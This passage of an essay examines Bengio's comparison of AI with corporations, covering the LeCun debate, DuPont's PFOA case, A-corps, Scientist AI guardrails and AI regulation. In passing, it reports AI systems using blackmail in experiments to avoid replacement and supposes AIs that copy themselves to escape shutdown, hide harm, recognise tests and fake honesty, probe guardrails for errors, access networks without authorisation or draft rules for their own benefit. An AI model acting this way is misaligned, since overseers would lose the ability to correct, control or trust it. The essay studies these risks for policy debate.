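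The tax holiday seems to fit Bengio's description of more profit without more social value. Congress wanted the money to go into investment and jobs in the United States. Research that Chen and colleagues review found that companies paid shareholders 60 to 92 cents of each returning dollar, but another study found little change in payouts. It also found no rise in domestic investment, at least among companies that weren't short of capital.

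### LeCun's case for law

In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun argued that aligning powerful agents is an old problem. He said that people correct children by teaching them and adults by making laws, and have even corrected "super-human and super-intelligent entities, such as corporations and governments". He admitted that correcting such entities sometimes fails, and called those failures a more immediate threat to humanity than AI.

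LeCun expected machines to be much easier to control. A law can only give a person or company a reason to behave well, by threatening punishment, but engineers can change a machine's objectives. He also imagined defensive AI systems that would police other AI systems.

Bengio conceded that people have much more control over machines than over other people, because they can design and train a machine's objective. He hoped that an AI that had learned values would handle unforeseen situations better than one with hard rules, and similarly suggested penalizing companies for harm. When LeCun said that people must update objectives as problems emerge, Bengio replied, "this is true", but he still worried that there may not be enough time to do so as agents become more powerful.

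LeCun is right that law can restrain a very powerful agent that still cares only about profit, and the Clean Air Act is good evidence for that. He is also right that rewriting an objective could work better than punishment. DuPont had a reason to hide what it knew because it would lose money if anyone found out, but an AI that really wanted to avoid poisoning people would have no such reason.

The people in charge can change an objective only if they know it needs changing. Congress could have restricted PFOA at any time, but it didn't because outsiders knew almost nothing about the chemical. Similarly, the ability to edit an AI's objective wouldn't help much if the AI hid the harm it was doing. The people in charge must also be willing to act. Russell remarked that people could not switch off Facebook's system because it belonged to a corporation designed to maximize profit. LeCun's AI police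 could have similar trouble, since even human regulators sometimes leave to work for the companies they regulate.

Bengio's reply also has a gap, because the DuPont case shows that correction can be very slow but not that more powerful agents leave less time for it. DuPont escaped serious penalties for 33 years because the harm was slow and hard to trace and the company kept quiet, not because it was too powerful for anyone to react in time.

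LeCun expected mistakes with AI, as with early jetliners that lost their wings and cars that had no seat belts. Engineers could learn from those accidents because each killed a limited number of people. PFOA did terrible damage around one plant, but there was still time to stop using it. Bengio fears that an AI's first serious mistake could be too large to recover from. If that is possible, a long record of correcting corporations after they cause harm offers little reassurance about AI.

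## What Bengio concludes for the oversight of AI

Companies depend on people, and outsiders learned most of what they know about DuPont and ExxonMobil through those people. Employees write memos that lawyers have to hand over in lawsuits. An engineer can refuse an order or call a journalist, and a manager who breaks the law can go to prison.

An AI system that works without people removes most of these checks. In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio explains why people might not be able to unplug it either. Software is easy to copy, so the system may keep running somewhere else. It may also gain power too quickly or too quietly for anyone to react, and people who depend on its services may resist turning it off, just as people who depend on oil companies resist shutting them down.

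In other ways, AI is easier to oversee than a corporation. Researchers can run a model through the same scenario a thousand times and change one detail each time, but nobody can rerun DuPont's 1984 decision to see whether it would have bought a cheaper incinerator. Researchers can also retrain the model, as LeCun stressed. These advantages shrink if the model recognizes the test. Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that today's systems probably can, so a model that seems honest may be pretending. Looking inside the model can't yet settle whether it is. Anyone with a copy can examine its billions of numbers, but nobody has much idea what they mean, according to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026).

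### Why corporations have not destroyed us

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace uses the comparison to challenge the usual argument that AI could end humanity. She applies the same reasoning to corporations. In her version, they pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and the largest can do far more than any individual, so we should expect them to gradually take control of the future. Corporations do cause real problems, but few people expect them to wipe out humanity, so Grace thinks the argument proves too much.

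She considers the possible replies that corporations may be safe because the humans inside them restrain them, or because they are not smart or coherent enough to be dangerous. If so, she says, the argument about AI has to mention these differences. Bengio's argument does, since he imagines systems that are smarter than the largest corporations and can run without people. In his view, corporations haven't destroyed us because voters, courts and rivals can still outweigh them, but a much more powerful AI could overcome those checks.

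This is a good answer, but it makes the history of corporations less useful to him. If people survive corporations because corporations are weak and need people, that history can't show what happens when those limits disappear. Bengio has to argue separately that AI will become powerful enough to escape them, and Grace doubts that intelligence alone would make it that powerful. She cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. She also imagines very capable AI systems that try to maximize Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. In her scenario, people buy too much from Amazon, but killing everyone never seems to be the best way to increase sales.

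Salaries are a poor guide here, because a clever person can't make a million copies of himself. Grace accepts that the amount of thinking matters and that AI systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could take over. Governments, not corporations, are also the most powerful organizations people have built, and some have killed millions of their own citizens, so a comparison that included them would be less reassuring.

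### Should AI agents become corporations?

Arbel and colleagues want the law to recognize the resemblance between corporations and AI. Before a court can punish an AI, it has to identify which AI caused the harm. In their example, an assistant asked to speed up a home's internet connection starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. When the FBI arrives three months later to ask about unauthorized access to a defense contractor's network, some of those models no longer exist.

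Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and every action on its behalf would need a secure digital certificate. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the AIs running an A-corp would have a reason to keep out others that might waste its assets or get it fined. Badly run A-corps would go broke. Courts could deter the rest by threatening to take their assets, even if none of the AIs cared about the law.

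The proposal relies on the threat of penalties, which did not deter DuPont, and an A-corp with few assets has little to lose. But the proposal would make violators more likely to be caught, because businesses would have to check an AI's certificate before dealing with it.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, worries more about who will write the rules. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had drafted. Several Claude models helped write the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behavior. Kolt imagines an AI that drafts lenient cryptocurrency rules because it, or other AIs, will trade under them.

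He also doubts that the threat of punishment will work. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, a superhuman AI may be impossible to disable, and its motives may be unlike those of a person or company. He would prefer AI that treats obeying the law as a duty and so respects its spirit as well as its letter. Nobody knows how to build such an AI, or how to tell it from one that only behaves well during tests.

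Kolt warns that granting AI agents broad legal rights could backfire. He points to corporations, some of which became powerful enough after the law recognized them to shape it for antisocial ends. Arbel and colleagues expect a similar objection and reply that humans will still have the vote and can use it to tax A-corps or limit their size. But companies already lobby the people who set taxes, which supports Kolt's warning. Refusing to create A-corps wouldn't remove the danger, though, because an AI working for an ordinary company can also draft laws and lobby.

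### A guardrail against loopholes

Bengio's main defense against loophole-seeking is to limit agency, the capacity to pursue goals in the world without step-by-step direction. In his 2023 essay, he suggested banning powerful AI systems, for example those beyond GPT-4, that have autonomy and agency. Bengio and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that developers can also reduce an agent's agency by narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions or letting it plan only a short way ahead.

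The paper proposes Scientist AI, a system that estimates what is true but has no goals. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system must distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true". If ExxonMobil questioned climate science in an advertisement, for example, the system should consider whether the company's interests explain the advertisement, not just repeat its claims.

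A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an agent that someone else has built. It lists the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the chance that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant under the rule "do not poison anyone". It proposes releasing a little-studied chemical into a river. The guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance (a made-up figure) of breaking the rule.

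| What "poison" might mean | Chance that this is what people meant | Chance that the release violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Expose people to a chemical the law lists as toxic | 90% | 0.1% |
| Expose people to anything that makes them ill | 10% | 5% |

If each reading is weighted by how likely it is, the chance of a violation is 0.59%, so a guardrail that used this average would allow the release. But the chance of violating at least one reading is at least 5%, so Bengio's guardrail blocks the release. Finding one convenient reading doesn't help the agent, because the plan has to pass the other too.

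Someone still has to decide which readings are plausible. If the developers ignored any reading less than 20% likely to be the intended one, the release would go ahead. If they included every far-fetched reading, the guardrail would block almost everything, and a company in a hurry would turn it off.

The guardrail also has to withstand an agent that keeps looking for the guardrail's mistakes. If it wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits a thousand harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio made a similar point to LeCun in 2019, saying that optimizing against a fixed judge doesn't work. The 2025 paper suggests strengthening the guardrail during use wherever an attack exposes a weakness. It also notes that more research is needed to tell whether a guardrail can guarantee safety, especially against an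 agent that hides its goals.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses the risk that the predictor itself might be deceptive. To let serious harm through, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor if certain assumptions about training hold and dangerous predictors are as rare as the paper argues. The proof doesn't cover what people do with an honest predictor, such as making it part of an agent.

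Bengio now wants to build such an agent. He told Wiblin that a predictor can estimate whether an action will achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and that choosing actions by those estimates turns the predictor into an agent. He believes that similar mathematics can guarantee the agent's safety. In 2023 he thought the safest AI would have no agency, but he says the world is demanding agents.

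### Penalties, licenses and limits on power

A guardrail wouldn't stop people from using AI to do harm that is legal. In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio hoped for AI with learned values and applied the same idea to companies. He said governments should penalize companies, for example through taxes, when they hurt the common good, "even if they are not directly violating an explicit law".

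Such a penalty would make loopholes less valuable, but companies would struggle to predict what they might be penalized for. They would also have a new reason to lobby whoever decides what the common good is. Private lawsuits already impose some penalties of this kind, and they account for most of what DuPont paid, although the payments came decades late.

Bengio's newer proposal for compulsory liability insurance could help with the delay. If an insurer thought an AI company had a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, it would have to charge at least $10 million a year to break even. The company would pay before anyone was hurt, and would have a reason to become safer if that lowered the premium. But an insurer can only price risks it knows about, and it couldn't pay for a catastrophe that destroyed it too.

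He proposed the insurance in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026). He also called for governments to license the most advanced AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to report all security incidents and show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as to deploy. This would put the burden of proof on the company, unlike the law that helped DuPont. The experts' independence matters because companies could lobby the licensing office too.

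Since 2019, Bengio has wanted to limit the power of any single person, company or AI. In the 2023 FAQ, he suggested that neutral international organizations should develop the most powerful systems and that a broad group of people should decide how to use them. By April 2026, he was proposing a treaty in which a group of countries, at first probably democracies, would agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and never use it to dominate others. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent accidental loss of control.

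Little of this program depends on the comparison with corporations. The comparison comes closest to supporting the 2019 proposals, but even there Bengio reasons from AI to companies when he suggests the penalties. He proposes Scientist AI because he thinks the way developers train today's systems gives those systems goals that nobody chose. He defends licensing by pointing to other dangerous technologies, and the treaty by arguing that a rogue AI would threaten every country, much as nuclear war does.

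### The companies that build AI

AI companies are themselves corporations, so society has to worry about their goals as well as those of their systems. Bengio made this point in the FAQ, writing that "we build AI systems and the corporations around them" with goals that may not match society's. A company under pressure to make money may release a system before anyone knows how to control it. Bengio told the World Economic Forum (2026) that competition between companies and between countries was leading people to ignore known failures, such as AI systems in experiments that used blackmail to avoid being replaced.

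In April 2026, Bengio compared this competition to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company rationally cuts corners and everyone ends up worse off. In September, he told the Security Council that the companies were not trapped and could slow down if they chose. Both can be true, since any company can slow down without being able to make its rivals do the same. This is a reason for rules that bind all of them.

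Bengio's alternative is LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI. It has no shareholders to push it to release a product for profit. In January 2026, he told Fortune (2026) that his research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by April, and by October Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million. It would still need billions to train a model as large as the leading companies' best. That need could make it harder for LawZero to stay independent. OpenAI also started as a non-profit and later created a for-profit arm to pay for computing power.

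In his open letter that October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked researchers at the leading companies to consider whether their work was pushing humanity toward the brink. He wrote that safety efforts there sometimes conflict with the main goal of releasing the next model. He conceded that the chief executives face real pressure from shareholders and competitors, but argued that they still have a choice. He did not expect enough government regulation in time, even though the companies were asking for it.

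The letter appeals to employees' ability to walk out, a restraint on corporations that autonomous AI would lack. But if the people who care most about safety leave, those who stay may be less likely to object to a dangerous release. Bengio acknowledges that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Leaving will also hurt the companies less as AI takes over more of the research, which gives employees who want to use this leverage another reason to do so soon.

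### Will any of it arrive in time?

Critics of Scientist AI doubt that it will work as well in practice as in theory. They also argue that the leading companies are advancing so quickly, and spending so much, that it may arrive too late to matter. Wiblin put it to Bengio that if honest predictors were more capable, the companies should already be investing in them. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too busy competing to try a different approach. He admitted that success wasn't guaranteed, but said that even a 1% chance of everyone dying justified trying several approaches.

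That is a good reason to fund LawZero, but it doesn't make LawZero likely to succeed. The guardrail has better prospects than a full rival to the leading models, because it only has to predict harm and developers could start by adapting existing language models. But it would have to keep up with the agents it checks. Companies would also have to use it, and there may be no way to force them to if Bengio is right that regulation will come too late.

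The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios stated this position to the UN Security Council in September 2025, a year before Bengio's speech. Bengio's group of countries could start without the United States and set conditions for selling AI in its members' markets, but it could not decide what American companies train at home. His letter recalls a discouraging precedent from 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would leave the arms race first.

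Domestic rules face a different objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. According to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means companies bending regulation to serve themselves. Bengio makes the same accusation against corporations in general when he writes about lobbying.

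The charge is plausible, because a large company can afford tests and audits that would ruin a small competitor. But a rule can help the company that proposed it and still protect the public, so it matters whether the rule would also stop that company from doing something profitable and dangerous. A government that can block risky training could do that, if it were willing to act against the company that had asked for the law. Having experts independent of the companies, as Bengio demands, would make this more likely. Bengio has his own interest, though, because LawZero would benefit if governments required the kind of guardrail it is building.
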